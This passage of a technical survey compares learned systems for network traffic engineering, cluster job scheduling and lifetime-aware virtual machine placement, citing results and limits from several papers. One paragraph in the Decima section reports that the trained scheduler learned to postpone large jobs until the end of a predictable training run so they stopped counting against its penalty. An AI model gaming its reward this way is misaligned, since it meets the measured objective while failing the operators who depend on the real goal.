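Because each demand is handled separately, training has to coordinate them. Teal treats each demand as a reinforcement learner and gives them all the same reward, the total traffic routed. Perry and colleagues had called reinforcement learning "overkill" for this problem, and an earlier scheme of that kind did extremely badly in their tests. But that total has no usable gradient once links overflow and drop traffic, and reinforcement learning needs only the score. Teal allocated 2.3% to 2.5% less traffic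 when its designers replaced the score with a smooth approximation and trained the system as DOTE does. They also assume that one interval's splits do not affect the next interval's traffic, so each decision can be scored on its own, which makes the task easier than most reinforcement learning problems.

The resulting splits may still overload some links. A repair step therefore runs two to five rounds of a classical method called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), which turns each capacity limit into a penalty. Each round adjusts the splits, then updates the penalties based on which limits are still exceeded. These few rounds reduce the overloads but may not eliminate them. Leaving the step out reduced the traffic carried by 2% to 2.5%. ADMM alone would be no faster than a solver, because it needs far too many rounds when it starts from random splits.

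On the 754-site network, Teal computed an allocation in 0.95 seconds and served 90.6% of demand, while the exact solver served 87.2%. The solver served less only because its allocations arrived late. When computing time was ignored, Teal served 4.8% less than the solver. The closest competitor was LP-top, a heuristic that runs a solver on the largest 10% of demands and sends the rest down their shortest paths. At 754 sites, LP-top served slightly more traffic than Teal but took 27 times as long. At 1,739 sites, LP-top took about three minutes, and Teal served 6% more traffic. On a small network, a solver finishes within a second, and Teal has no advantage.

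Teal also withstood moderate changes in traffic. One test added random fluctuations to each demand, with 2 to 20 times the variance of its normal changes from one interval to the next. Teal was still the best system at 10 times, but fell 2.3% behind LP-top at 20 times. Another test spread traffic more evenly over the pairs of sites. Teal stayed ahead in that test, while LP-top lost about 10% because it depends on a few demands being much larger than the others.

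Teal's developers warn that it does well by "overfitting" to one network and its usual demands, and they did not test it under massive unforeseen changes. For such cases, they suggest running LP-top alongside Teal and switching to it if it keeps producing better traffic splits. On the largest network, this fallback would respond about three minutes late.

### Bursty demands

DOTE minimizes average utilization, so it gives little weight to rare bursts. Google's Jupiter datacenter networks, which also use traffic engineering, guard against bursts with a hand-written rule called hedging. Hedging limits the *sensitivity* of every path, which is the share rₚ divided by the capacity of the path's narrowest link. If a demand unexpectedly grows by one unit, the utilization of that link grows by this amount. Hedging spreads traffic out, so some of it takes longer routes even when demand is steady.

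*FIGRET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with three sites, A, B and C, joined by links of capacity 2. The demands from A to B, A to C and B to C are normally 1, but any of them may jump to 4. Sending all traffic directly gives U = 0.5 normally and 2 in a burst. Sending half of each demand through the third site gives 0.75 normally and 1.5 in a burst. If only the demand from B to C ever bursts, diverting 37.5% of it through A and sending the other demands directly is better, giving 0.69 normally and 1.25 in a burst.

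FIGRET learns which demands to hedge. It keeps DOTE's design but adds a penalty to the training objective:

Σ σ² · S,

where the sum covers all pairs of sites, σ² is the variance of a pair's demand in the training data, and S is the highest sensitivity among its paths. Demands that used to fluctuate are therefore spread out, and steady ones can take the best path. On traffic between server racks in two Meta clusters, FIGRET's average utilization was 4.5% and 5.3% lower than DOTE's. Severe congestion, which Liu and colleagues define as more than twice the optimal utilization, was 41% and 53.9% rarer. Compared with Google's hedging, average utilization was 9% to 34% lower across the networks they tested. Some of that gain does not require learning, however. When they let the limit in Google's rule vary with each demand's variance, using a simple linear formula, average utilization in normal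 conditions fell by 5% without any loss of protection.

The penalty relies on past variance, so FIGRET is vulnerable if different demands start to burst. Liu and colleagues added random fluctuations of twice the normal standard deviation to the rack-level traffic of Meta's database cluster, and performance fell by 16.1% on average. When they gave the largest fluctuations to the demands that had been steadiest in training, it fell by 38.6%. They consider such a reversal unlikely because the ranking of demands by variance hardly changed between their training and test data, but the Meta trace covers only one day. They also found that training on older data reduced FIGRET's performance by at most 2.5% on average, though that data was only hours older.

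### Faster reactions and changing networks

All these systems depend on a central controller, which takes time to collect measurements and send out new splits. RedTE avoids this delay by giving every site its own model. While the network runs, each model receives only local information, such as the traffic waiting at its site and the capacity of the outgoing links. During training, a second model at each site, the critic, scores the local decisions using information from the whole network, so that the first model learns to make decisions that work well for the network as a whole.

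This description comes from *Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competing system from FIGRET's lead author. The paper criticizes RedTE because a site's model becomes outdated when the network around it changes, and because training took more than 80 gigabytes of graphics memory on all but the smallest networks.

Changes to the network are also a problem for DOTE and FIGRET, because their outputs correspond to a fixed list of paths. A new set of paths makes the trained model unusable immediately. Teal handles temporary link failures by setting the failed link's capacity to zero, but it needs 6 to 10 hours of retraining after a permanent addition to the network. Such changes are common. Liu and colleagues cite the HARP paper's finding of tens of distinct network layouts within a few weeks. An operator who retrains after each change has to return to a slower solver until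 retraining finishes.

HARP was designed for changing networks. It builds a description of each path from the links along it, whatever the network's layout, and then repeatedly adjusts how traffic is split among the paths. It needs a lot of memory because it processes every path separately and stores the intermediate results. On the 754-site network, training took more than 80 gigabytes, and running the trained model took about 72.

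Geminet gets the same flexibility from a smaller model. Optimization methods such as gradient descent apply the same update rule on every network, using only quantities like link utilization and demand. Geminet learns such a rule rather than the splits themselves. It also uses one variable per link, which acts as a penalty for using that link, and calculates the path splits from these penalties. With four paths per pair of sites, a network of 754 sites has about 2.3 million paths but only 1,790 links.

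Liu and colleagues report that Geminet matches HARP's quality across every kind of change they tested and trains 18 times faster. Its neural network has 0.04% as many parameters as DOTE's, but the memory saving is much smaller because intermediate results take up most of the memory. On the 754-site network, Geminet and DOTE both needed just under 10 gigabytes to train.

Other recent work focuses on failures. *ReWeave* (2025) reuses DOTE's direct mapping from past demands to splits to recover from broken links. In *NeuroRisk*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) plan for many possible failures in advance and criticize how earlier systems keep links within capacity. When maximizing routed traffic, DOTE divides all its allocations by the same factor until no link is overloaded. If one link with a capacity of 1 is overloaded by half, every allocation shrinks by a third, and a full, unrelated link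 with a capacity of 100 loses about 33 units of traffic. NeuroRisk instead divides each link's capacity among the paths that cross it, so no link can be overloaded, though the resulting allocation may still be poor.

### LMTE: a language model as the controller

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMTE*, suspected that small networks trained on one operator's traffic would always generalize badly, so they used a language model. LMTE takes the first eight layers of Llama 3, an openly available model, and leaves their parameters unchanged. Small trained networks encode the recent traffic matrices and the layout of the paths as vectors like those the language model normally receives for words. A text prompt describes the task and the network, and can mention that a particular link is down. A trained output network converts the language model's output into splits. As in DOTE, the training objective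 is the utilization that the splits would have caused.

Yuan and colleagues support the design by proving that a suitable language model exists, but they don't prove that training will find it. The version of the problem they write down, with freely divisible traffic and fixed paths, is a linear program, and efficient exact algorithms for linear programs have existed for decades. They nevertheless call the problem NP-hard, the usual term for problems with no known efficient exact algorithm.

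On two large networks with artificial traffic, LMTE's average utilization was 8% to 15% lower than the best alternative's. Every language model tested did better than a version of LMTE with the language model removed, so the pretrained layers contribute something. A model with 3 billion parameters achieved more than 90% of the performance of one with 13 billion. LMTE is slower than DOTE and FIGRET, but on large networks it is still more than ten times faster than a solver.

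The drift test for LMTE was harder than those for DOTE and FIGRET. Yuan and colleagues trained both LMTE and FIGRET on different quarters of each trace and tested them on the end of it. The table shows how much worse they performed on GEANT, whose public trace covers four months, than when trained on the first three quarters together.

| Training data | LMTE | FIGRET |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 15.3% | 20.8% |
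| Second quarter | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| Third quarter | 2.5% | 5.8% |

All three training sets were the same size, so the large differences in results must come mainly from the period each set covered. Training on data from a month or two earlier could make LMTE perform about 16% worse on this network, although the drop stayed below 8% on the two other networks with real traffic. An operator could avoid most of this drop by retraining regularly. The results also suggest that FIGRET was barely affected by drift on Meta's one-day trace because the trace was so short.

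### Faster optimization without learning

Learned systems are appealing largely because conventional solvers are slow, but conventional optimization has become faster too. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents OnlineTE, which uses the same ADMM method as Teal's repair step but distributes the work. Each switch adjusts the splits for its own demands, while coordinators track the switches' combined traffic on shared links. In effect, the method penalizes crowded links, and the switches move traffic away from them until no further move helps. When a demand changes, the process restarts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. In the two-link example, the switch would detect the overload at once and move traffic to the larger link until both were near 0.87.

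Ghavidel and colleagues tested OnlineTE on an emulated version of the 754-site network, changing 5% of the demands every 20 seconds. It typically came within 1% of the optimum in a few seconds, although it took 30 to 40 seconds after some link failures. They compared it with DeDe, another recent optimizer without learning, which computed near-optimal splits every five minutes. Over each ten-minute run, DeDe's accumulated distance from the lowest possible utilization was two to three times OnlineTE's, because DeDe's splits became outdated.

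OnlineTE can also choose the paths, which most systems treat as fixed. Under heavy load, the best splits over 16 preset paths per pair left the busiest link at a utilization of about 1.1, while free choice of paths lowered this to 0.985. A learned controller that only splits traffic among preset paths cannot close this gap, however good its model is.

Ghavidel and colleagues did not test OnlineTE against learned systems, because they found no models trained for their networks and traffic. Teal still computes an answer faster, in under a second, but it does not guarantee the answer's quality and would normally have to wait for the next five-minute cycle before using it. OnlineTE does not yet handle traffic priorities or fairness, which cloud providers need.

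### What runs in production

The traffic engineering systems known to run in production do not use learned splits. In 2023, Perry and colleagues wrote that the standard in production is to optimize for predicted demands, citing Google's and Microsoft's networks as examples. In 2026, Ghavidel and colleagues wrote that most deployed systems still use a central controller with heuristics, and that some use approximation algorithms with a guaranteed maximum error.

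The published results for DOTE, Teal, FIGRET, Geminet and LMTE come only from recorded or artificial traffic. DOTE's tests included weeks of traffic from Microsoft's network, and Teal's used 20 days of it. But Teal's tests on larger networks assigned Microsoft's demands to randomly chosen pairs of sites. FIGRET's tests on Meta clusters used real traffic but an invented layout, because traffic engineering is rare in networks built the way Meta's were. The Geminet paper describes the existing learned systems, including RedTE and HARP, as impractical for production. This is a competitor's judgement, but it is based on specific concerns about memory use and retraining.

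In the FIGRET paper, Liu and colleagues name two obstacles to deploying learned methods: they sometimes produce invalid solutions, and operators find them hard to interpret. They answer the first by noting that dividing each output by the total always yields valid shares, and the second by noting that FIGRET visibly spreads out the demands that fluctuate most. Valid shares can still overload a link, as the old 6/3 split did by 40% in the two-link example.

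Replaying recorded traffic also leaves out a feedback effect. In a live network, senders slow down when a link is congested, but recorded demands stay the same whatever the controller does. A poor traffic split in a live network would therefore reduce the demand measured next, and a system like DOTE would base its next decision on that distorted measurement.

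## Job schedulers trained by reinforcement learning

A job scheduler's decisions affect what a cluster can do much later. A large job that starts now may occupy machines that a dozen short jobs will need in a minute. Teal scores each traffic split on its own, under the assumption that the split doesn't affect the next interval's traffic. A scheduler's reward has to include delayed effects, so scheduling is a more natural use of reinforcement learning than splitting traffic is.

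### DeepRM: learning to keep machines free

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presented an early example, DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a simulated cluster with two resources, such as processors and memory. Its neural network takes small images and a counter as input. One image per resource shows which jobs will occupy it over the next 20 time steps, other images show what the first ten waiting jobs need, and the counter covers the rest of the queue. The network starts one of the ten jobs at a time, and the clock advances only when the network chooses to stop or picks a job that does not fit. DeepRM can therefore start several jobs in one time step without choosing among all 1,024 subsets of the ten jobs.

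The goal is a low average *slowdown*, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by its running time. At every step, each job in the system adds −1/T to the reward, where T is its running time. A job that runs for two steps but spends six in the system has a slowdown of 3 and adds −1/2 to the reward six times, for a total of −3.

At a load of 130% of the cluster's capacity, DeepRM's average slowdown was 2.81, compared with 4.59 for the best heuristic, which favours jobs that are short and fit well into the free space. The heuristic had a lower average completion time, 16.25 steps against 17.55, but this version of DeepRM had a reward that did not measure completion time. A version of DeepRM trained on completion time averaged 15.08 steps.

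DeepRM's advantage came from holding jobs back. At 110% load, it left a job waiting in 23.4% of time steps although there was room for it. These were almost always long jobs, and the free space went to short jobs that arrived soon afterwards. This suited the training workload, in which 80% of jobs were short. If the short jobs stopped coming, holding long jobs back would leave machines idle. Mao and colleagues say that the policy needs retraining when the cluster or workload changes notably. They simplified the problem by treating the cluster as one pool of resources and each job as a single block of known length.

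### Decima: job graphs of any shape

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, a system built to schedule jobs in Spark, a widely used data-processing system. A Spark job is a graph of stages. Each stage applies one operation to many pieces of data in parallel, and it can start only after the stages it depends on have finished. Extra workers speed up a job only up to a point. With 100 gigabytes of input, one benchmark query kept getting faster up to 40 parallel tasks, while another gained nothing beyond 20.

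For each stage, Decima observes the number of tasks left, their average duration, the workers already on the stage, the free workers, and whether those free workers already belong to the job. The number of stages varies from job to job, so these figures do not fit the fixed-size input of an ordinary neural network. Decima uses a graph neural network instead, as Teal does. It describes each stage v by a vector

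eᵥ = g(Σ f(eᵤ)) + xᵥ,

where xᵥ contains the observed figures and the sum covers the stages u that directly depend on v. The functions f and g are small neural networks. The calculation starts at a job's last stages and works backwards, so eᵥ can reflect all the work that has to wait for v. Decima uses the same f and g at every stage, so it can process a graph of any size or shape.

The outer function g lets Decima estimate the *critical path*, the longest chain of work that remains. If two branches after a stage need 10 and 90 seconds and can run in parallel, the chain beyond that stage takes 90 seconds, not 100. Applying f(x) = eⁿˣ to each time, adding the results, and applying g(x) = ln(x)/n to the total gives a value very close to the larger time when n is large, which a sum alone cannot do. When Mao and colleagues trained the network to find critical paths, it was nearly perfect on new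 graphs, while a version without g never became reliable.

Other small networks summarize each job and the whole cluster. Decima then chooses which stage runs next and the maximum number of workers that stage's job may have. It gives the stage free workers up to that limit and repeats the process until no workers are free or no stage is ready. It can choose only stages that are ready to run, which rules out one kind of illegal decision. Its decisions are rarely late, because each takes less than 15 milliseconds and they are usually seconds apart.

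The reward after decision k is

rₖ = −(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) · Jₖ,

where tₖ is the time of the decision and Jₖ is the number of jobs in the system since the previous one. Three jobs in the system for ten seconds cost 30 points. Penalizing the number of jobs shortens completion times because of Little's law, which states that the average number of jobs in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If a job arrives every 45 seconds and stays for 90, there are two jobs in the system on average. The scheduler cannot change the arrival rate, so it can lower this number only by finishing jobs sooner.

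### Random arrivals and noisy rewards

Decima trains in a simulator. After each simulated run, the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α · Σ ∇log π(sₖ, aₖ) · (Rₖ − bₖ),

where π(sₖ, aₖ) is the probability of choosing action aₖ in state sₖ, Rₖ is the total reward from decision k onwards, and α is the step size. The baseline bₖ is an average total reward. Decisions followed by a better total than the baseline become more likely.

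The total depends heavily on which jobs arrive next, which makes training difficult. Suppose two runs with a burst of large jobs score −900 and −1,100, and two quiet runs score −90 and −110. The overall average is −550. Compared with that average, the better busy run looks bad and the worse quiet run looks good, so training would reinforce the wrong decisions.

Decima removes this noise by replaying the same sequence of arrivals in several runs and averaging only over those runs. The baselines in the example become −1,000 and −100, so the run that scored −900 is now correctly rated 100 points better than average. DeepRM had already compared runs this way, but over short, fixed sets of jobs. At loads above 75%, the technique halved Decima's average completion time. It requires a simulator, because arrivals on a live cluster cannot be repeated exactly.

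Continuous job arrivals also make training difficult, because an untrained policy completes jobs so slowly that it builds up a backlog it cannot clear and then trains under those conditions. Mao and colleagues therefore keep the early training runs short and gradually lengthen later ones. They end each run at a random time because, when the policy could predict the end, it postponed large jobs until the run was over, when unfinished jobs no longer added to its penalty. In a cluster that runs continuously, such a policy would postpone those jobs indefinitely.

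### Decima's results on familiar and unfamiliar workloads

Mao and colleagues tested Decima on a real Spark cluster of 25 virtual machines running 50 workers. The jobs were database queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark, with inputs of 2 to 100 gigabytes. The strongest heuristic divided workers among jobs by job size, using one tuned parameter. When 20 jobs arrived together, Decima's average completion time was 21% lower than this heuristic's. When 1,000 jobs arrived at random, one every 45 seconds on average, Decima's average was 29% lower, and the other heuristics could not keep up with the arrivals. Decima gained most in the busiest hours, when it finished jobs about twice as fast as the tuned heuristic.

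Decima was also tested in a simulated cluster with up to 30,000 workers, using a record of about 20,000 jobs from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained on the first half of the record, and on the second half its average job completion time was 32% lower than the best heuristic's. This shows that the method can handle large clusters and real job graphs, but both halves of the record came from the same cluster and period.

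Another experiment changed the arrival rate between training and use. All the tests used one job every 45 seconds.

| Scheduler | Average completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best heuristic | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained at one job every 45 seconds | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained at one job every 75 seconds | 104.8 |
| Decima, trained on rates from 42 to 75 seconds | 82.3 |
| The same, with the current rate as an input | 76.6 |

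When Decima was trained on the quieter workload, jobs took 60% longer than with matched training and 15% longer than under the heuristic. The test jobs were of the same kinds but arrived more often, so a modest distribution shift was enough to make Decima perform worse than a heuristic it had clearly beaten. Training on a range of arrival rates made Decima better than the heuristic again, but jobs still took 26% longer than with matched training. That range included the test rate, so this result does not show how Decima would perform at a rate outside it.

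Decima also did worse when jobs arrived in a different pattern than in training. When it trained only on batches of jobs that arrived all at once, it learned to leave the large jobs until last. When jobs arrived continuously, new small jobs kept pushing the large ones back, and above 65% load Decima did worse than the heuristic.

Changes in scale affected Decima's performance less. Its average completion time was 7.6% longer after training with a fifteenth as many jobs as in the test, and 3.3% longer after training with a tenth as many workers. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real workload could change more drastically than in their tests, and suggest training on worst-case workloads or adjusting the policy during use.

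### Learning only the weights

A more cautious design keeps the existing scheduler and uses learning only to tune it. Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Score*, tried this at Huawei. Schedulers such as Kubernetes and Google's Borg choose a machine for a job in two steps. Filters first exclude every machine that lacks the required memory, processors or location. Scoring functions then rate the remaining machines, for example by how full they are or how long the job's data would take to download. The job goes to the machine with the highest weighted total,

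w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

for the eight scoring functions in this experiment. Operators typically leave the weights equal, because tuning them by hand takes expertise and time.

The learner has five attempts at each new combination of cluster and workload, each a 100-second run in a simulator. The first attempt uses the default weights, and the learner proposes the other four one at a time, based on the results so far. Its reward is the percentage by which the best attempt beats the first. Because the default weights are among the five, the chosen weights cannot score below them in these runs, but they may do worse than the defaults if the workload changes later.

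On settings similar to those in training, performance with the learner was 33% better than with the default weights, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, and 20% better than with the best conventional tuning method. When Asenov and colleagues tested larger clusters, new mixes of hardware and new types of job, the advantage shrank to 20% over the default weights and 6% over the best conventional method.

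This design is safer because the filters still prevent illegal placements, and the scheduler keeps using its current weights if the learner is slow or fails. Engineers can also read and reset the eight weights. However, a bad set of weights could crowd jobs onto busy machines.

However, learning only the weights rules out many good decisions. Suppose that machine A scores 0.9 for tight packing and 0.2 for data access, B scores 0.5 and 0.7, and C scores 0.65 and 0.45. C may be the best compromise, but no pair of positive weights selects it, because it beats A only if data access has the larger weight and beats B only if packing does. Changing the weights also cannot make a job wait, reorder the queue or change a job's number of workers, which are the decisions that gave DeepRM and Decima their advantage.

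### How severe are tests with synthetic workloads?

Many recent schedulers encounter unfamiliar workloads only as artificial arrival patterns. *REACH* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains a scheduler for platforms that rent out idle GPUs in people's homes. These platforms are harder to manage than a datacenter because machines can go offline without warning. The scheduler scores every suitable GPU for a task and assigns the task to the highest-scoring ones. Its training workload followed a daily cycle with morning, afternoon and night phases.

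In simulation, REACH completed 62.33% of tasks on this familiar pattern. Yu and colleagues then tested it on four others: arrivals spread evenly over the day, a smooth wave, independent random arrivals, and sudden bursts. It did worst on the bursts, completing 49.67% of tasks, about a fifth fewer than on the familiar pattern. They describe performance as stable and point out that over 98.5% of completed tasks met their deadlines. But this figure excludes unfinished tasks, and between 38% and 51% of all tasks missed their deadlines.

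Yu and colleagues report no other scheduler's results on the four patterns, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to REACH itself. Bursts are hard for any scheduler, and the performance gap between REACH and other schedulers may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. In their other experiments, they compared REACH only with a greedy rule, random choice and round-robin. They acknowledge that REACH has no explicit mechanism for sudden bursts and suggest adding fallback heuristics.

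Patterns of this kind are a mild test because they mainly change the arrival times of tasks, while the tasks still come from the same library of templates. In a real cluster, several properties of the workload can change together, as when a new application brings larger jobs that all start at the same hour. John (2026) acknowledges in *Decentralized Task Scheduling in Distributed Systems* that even tasks generated from the statistics of a real Google workload may miss patterns in the original.

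Sgambati, Vakanski and Anderson (2025), in *Decentralized Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization (DD-PPO) for High Performance Computing Scheduling*, trained a supercomputer scheduler on more than 11.5 million real jobs from two machines. They then tested it on a synthetic workload and on the records of a third supercomputer, neither of which it had seen. On the synthetic workload, its average slowdown was 40.4, compared with 71.3 for running jobs in order of arrival and 35.5 for F1, a fixed formula that other researchers had derived using simulation and machine learning. On the real records, its average slowdown was 184.8, worse than the 159.9 for order of arrival, although its average waiting times were slightly shorter. Results varied so much between runs that neither comparison with order of arrival is conclusive, but the synthetic test alone would have suggested a large and general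 advantage over it.

### Why large clusters still use written rules

There appears to be no published account of a large production cluster running an end-to-end learned job scheduler, one that makes the scheduling decisions itself. Decima's tests outside simulation used 25 virtual machines, and the results for DeepRM, REACH, *Learning to Score* and the supercomputer scheduler all come from simulation. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, review machine learning for many kinds of scheduling, including factory work. They find several types of system in operational use, but no common basis for judging long-run performance in the field. They also warn that a system in use does not necessarily apply its schedules automatically.

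Published explanations for the low adoption of learned schedulers come mostly from researchers rather than operators. Sgambati and colleagues attribute it to difficult integration, risk aversion and reliance on established deterministic methods. They add that learned schedulers are hard to interpret and can struggle with complex constraints. *Learning to Schedule* (2025) cites the complex infrastructure needed for online training and the risk of poor performance while a learner explores. It instead proposes training a model on past records to predict how long a job would take on each machine, so that the scheduler can pick the fastest. Asenov and colleagues, who work for a cloud services company, are concerned about the safety of end-to-end reinforcement learning in production.

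Decima's designers also say that a policy specialized for one workload is hard to use at the level of a general-purpose cluster manager such as Borg, which serves many different applications. They suggest running Decima inside such a system, where it would control only the data-processing jobs.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI developer's own scheduler, which uses hand-written rules instead of a learned policy to manage training jobs that use up to about 10,000 accelerators. When an urgent job needs room, the scheduler stops the jobs whose interruption displaces the least work. When part of a job crashes, it restarts that part, preferably on the same machine, which still has the necessary data. It places jobs in under a minute. With jobs of this size, a reinforcement learning scheduler could idle thousands of accelerators with one mistake made while exploring.

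Some production schedulers use learning in narrower roles. Google, for instance, uses predicted lifetimes to place virtual machines, in work that includes its LAVA system. It also uses a scheduling rule written by its AlphaEvolve system.

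## Placing virtual machines and jobs with predicted lifetimes

Microsoft and Google use learned lifetime predictions in production to place VMs. They need predictions because customers do not say in advance when they will stop a VM.

### Why one long-lived VM matters

Suppose each host has room for four VMs, and requests arrive in groups: three VMs that will run for an hour, then one that will run for a month. An allocator that fills one host after another puts each group on its own host. An hour after the fourth group arrives, each of the four hosts holds a single VM. An allocator given the lifetimes would have put the four long-lived VMs on one host, and the other three hosts would now be free.

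Operators want completely empty hosts because only these can take the largest VMs. They can also update an empty host without disturbing anyone, or switch it to a low-power mode. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024), a paper on VM placement at Google, estimates that raising the share of empty hosts by one percentage point can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. According to Barbalho and colleagues, a 1% improvement in packing can save a large provider hundreds of millions of dollars.

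Only a small share of VM placements matters much. At Google, 88% of VMs run for less than an hour, but the remaining 12% use 98% of the processor time. An allocator that spends equal effort on every VM therefore spends most of it on VMs that run for less than an hour.

### Rare errors accumulate

A host receives many VMs over its life, and a single long-lived one among them is enough to keep it occupied. Suppose that a share p of the VMs labelled short-lived turn out to be long-lived, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in m placements is

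1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 1% and m = 70, this is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 50.5%. After 200 placements it is 87%.

Ling and colleagues, who give the example with 70 placements, describe the 1% as the chance of labelling a long-lived VM as short-lived, but the calculation needs the share of "short-lived" labels that are wrong. If a model mislabelled 1% of long-lived VMs and one VM in ten were long-lived, about 0.1% of "short-lived" labels would be wrong, and the chance of at least one error in 70 placements would be about 7%. An operator who wants to know how often hosts will get stuck therefore needs to measure errors among the VMs labelled short-lived.

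### Microsoft's Lifetime Alignment

Barbalho and colleagues designed an algorithm called Lifetime Alignment, which sorts VMs into classes by predicted lifetime. It also gives each host a class based on the longest predicted time that any of its VMs has left, so a host's class falls as its VMs approach their predicted end. The allocator first looks at hosts of the new VM's class and applies *best fit*, choosing the host that will have the least space left over. If none has room, it applies best fit to the other occupied hosts, and it opens an empty host only when no occupied host has room. VMs in the shortest class can go on any occupied host, where they fill gaps without staying long.

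In a simulation with perfect predictions, Lifetime Alignment raised the share of cores in use on occupied hosts from 82.1% with best fit alone to 85.1%. An offline heuristic given every future request reached 90.1%.

Real predictions were much worse. The production model uses *gradient-boosted decision trees*, which add up the outputs of many small trees. It labels each VM as likely to run for more or less than two hours. Its average precision was 59%, on a scale where 100% means every long-lived VM ranks above every short-lived one. In simulations with predictions of roughly this quality, the multi-class version of Lifetime Alignment barely improved on Microsoft's existing rule, while a two-class version improved packing by about 1.5%.

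Microsoft nevertheless deployed a third design, DPBFR, which gained only 0.6%. Azure's allocator applies many rules in a fixed order, each narrowing the set of candidate hosts. The best-fit rule sorts hosts into a few grades, so that several hosts of the same grade remain for later rules. DPBFR uses five grades for VMs that the model labels long-lived and three for all others, so tight packing counts for more when a VM is likely to stay. A wrong label makes the grading a little too coarse or too fine, whereas under Lifetime Alignment it can send the VM to the wrong kind of host.

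When Barbalho and colleagues varied prediction accuracy in simulation, DPBFR's gain hardly changed. They consider this stability valuable because cloud providers have to plan capacity in advance. The multi-class version of Lifetime Alignment outperformed the two-class version only once precision reached about 97%, which they call highly unlikely in practice. In 2023 they planned to move to the two-class version as their models improved.

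The production evidence for DPBFR is narrow. In ten clusters over three months, the hosts chosen for VMs labelled long-lived were 2% more densely packed. The rule directly favours tight packing for these VMs, so the figure confirms that it works as intended. Barbalho and colleagues do not report a production figure for all VMs, because too many other changes affected packing at the same time.

If a prediction arrives too late, which happens for less than 1% of requests, the allocator treats the VM as short-lived. Barbalho and colleagues chose this default because they consider it worse to label a short-lived VM long-lived than the reverse. Ling and colleagues disagree, because a VM wrongly labelled short-lived can block a host for months, whereas one wrongly labelled long-lived soon leaves. The design of DPBFR partly explains the disagreement. If DPBFR treats every VM as short-lived, it behaves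 exactly like Microsoft's previous rule, so "short-lived" is the cautious choice for that system.

Lee and Tang (2026), in *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement*, compared many placement algorithms on about 4.6 million VM requests from Azure. When the algorithms knew the exact lifetimes, grouping VMs by when they would end worked better than grouping them by how long they would run, but it was less robust to prediction errors. Updating a host's class as its VMs change, as Lifetime Alignment does, worked better than fixing it at the start. The best algorithm without lifetime information, and so unaffected by prediction errors, was First Fit, which uses the host that has been open longest among those with room. The test left out the 18% of requests whose VMs started before the 14-day record or outlasted it, including every VM that ran for more than two weeks.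 Those VMs keep hosts occupied longest.

### Google: predicting again while the VM runs

Microsoft's model makes one prediction, when the VM starts. Google's model can make a new one at any time, because it takes the VM's *uptime*, the time it has already run, as an input. It estimates the expected remaining lifetime given that uptime,

E(Tᵣ | Tᵤ),

where Tᵤ is the uptime and Tᵣ the time left. Suppose that half the VMs of some type run for one day and half for seven. At the start, the expected lifetime is four days, which is wrong for every one of them. But a VM of this type that has run for two days must be one of the long ones, so it has five days left. Ling and colleagues show a real group of VMs with an expected lifetime of 0.2 days at the start. Those still running after one day had an expected four days left, and those still running after seven days had ten.

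This model also uses gradient-boosted decision trees. To train it on the effect of uptime, Ling and colleagues turned each recorded VM into several training examples, one for a prediction made after 12.5% of its life, another for 25%, and so on. The other inputs include the VM's size, its zone and whether it uses local solid-state storage.

When the model labelled a new VM as likely to run for more than a week, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 70% of the VMs that did so and predicted too short a lifetime for the rest. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, started at 0.8, dipped slightly because very short uptimes made the model's predictions less accurate, and rose to over 0.9 once a VM had completed 40% of its life.

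### NILAS, a tie-breaker

Google has put one of three algorithms built on this model into production, non-invasive lifetime-aware scheduling (NILAS). It runs inside Borg, the cluster manager that also uses AlphaEvolve's rule. Borg filters out unsuitable hosts, then compares the rest using an ordered list of criteria, where each later criterion only breaks ties left by the earlier ones. One criterion is spreading a service over separate machines so that one failure cannot stop it. How tightly the VMs pack comes near the end of the list, and NILAS comes just before it.

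For each host still in the running, NILAS calculates how much the new VM would postpone the time at which the host becomes empty:

ΔT = max(predicted end of the new VM − predicted end of the host's last VM, 0).

NILAS then rounds ΔT to one of a few levels, with boundaries at 30, 60 and 90 minutes, 2 hours and so on up to a week. Suppose a new VM is predicted to run for 6 hours and 10 minutes, host A is predicted to be empty in 5 hours, and host B in 50 hours. Placing the VM on A would keep that host occupied for 70 minutes longer, so ΔT is 70 minutes, which is level 2. The VM would finish before B empties, so ΔT there is zero, which is level 0. NILAS therefore ranks B higher, and A can empty as predicted. If hosts have the same level, the packing criterion decides between them.

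NILAS updates the predictions for VMs already on a host based on how long they have been running. Suppose a VM predicted to last three hours has run for thirty. An allocator that relied on the first prediction would treat the host as about to empty and avoid placing long-lived VMs there. NILAS uses an updated estimate of perhaps several days, so it can add other long-lived VMs to this host and let different hosts empty.

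NILAS is near the end of the list, so it cannot override more important business goals, and a wrong prediction can only worsen packing. In a simulation with perfect predictions, an initially empty cluster, and NILAS at the top of the list, it came close to the theoretical maximum number of empty hosts. Ling and colleagues attribute its weaker real performance to prediction errors and its low rank.

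### LAVA and LARS

Another weakness of NILAS is that a host may never empty. When a VM outlives its prediction, the host's expected end time becomes later, so NILAS is more likely to place other long-lived VMs there, and some of these also overrun. The paper's second algorithm, also called LAVA, tries to prevent this by filling gaps on a host with VMs that should end much sooner than the rest.

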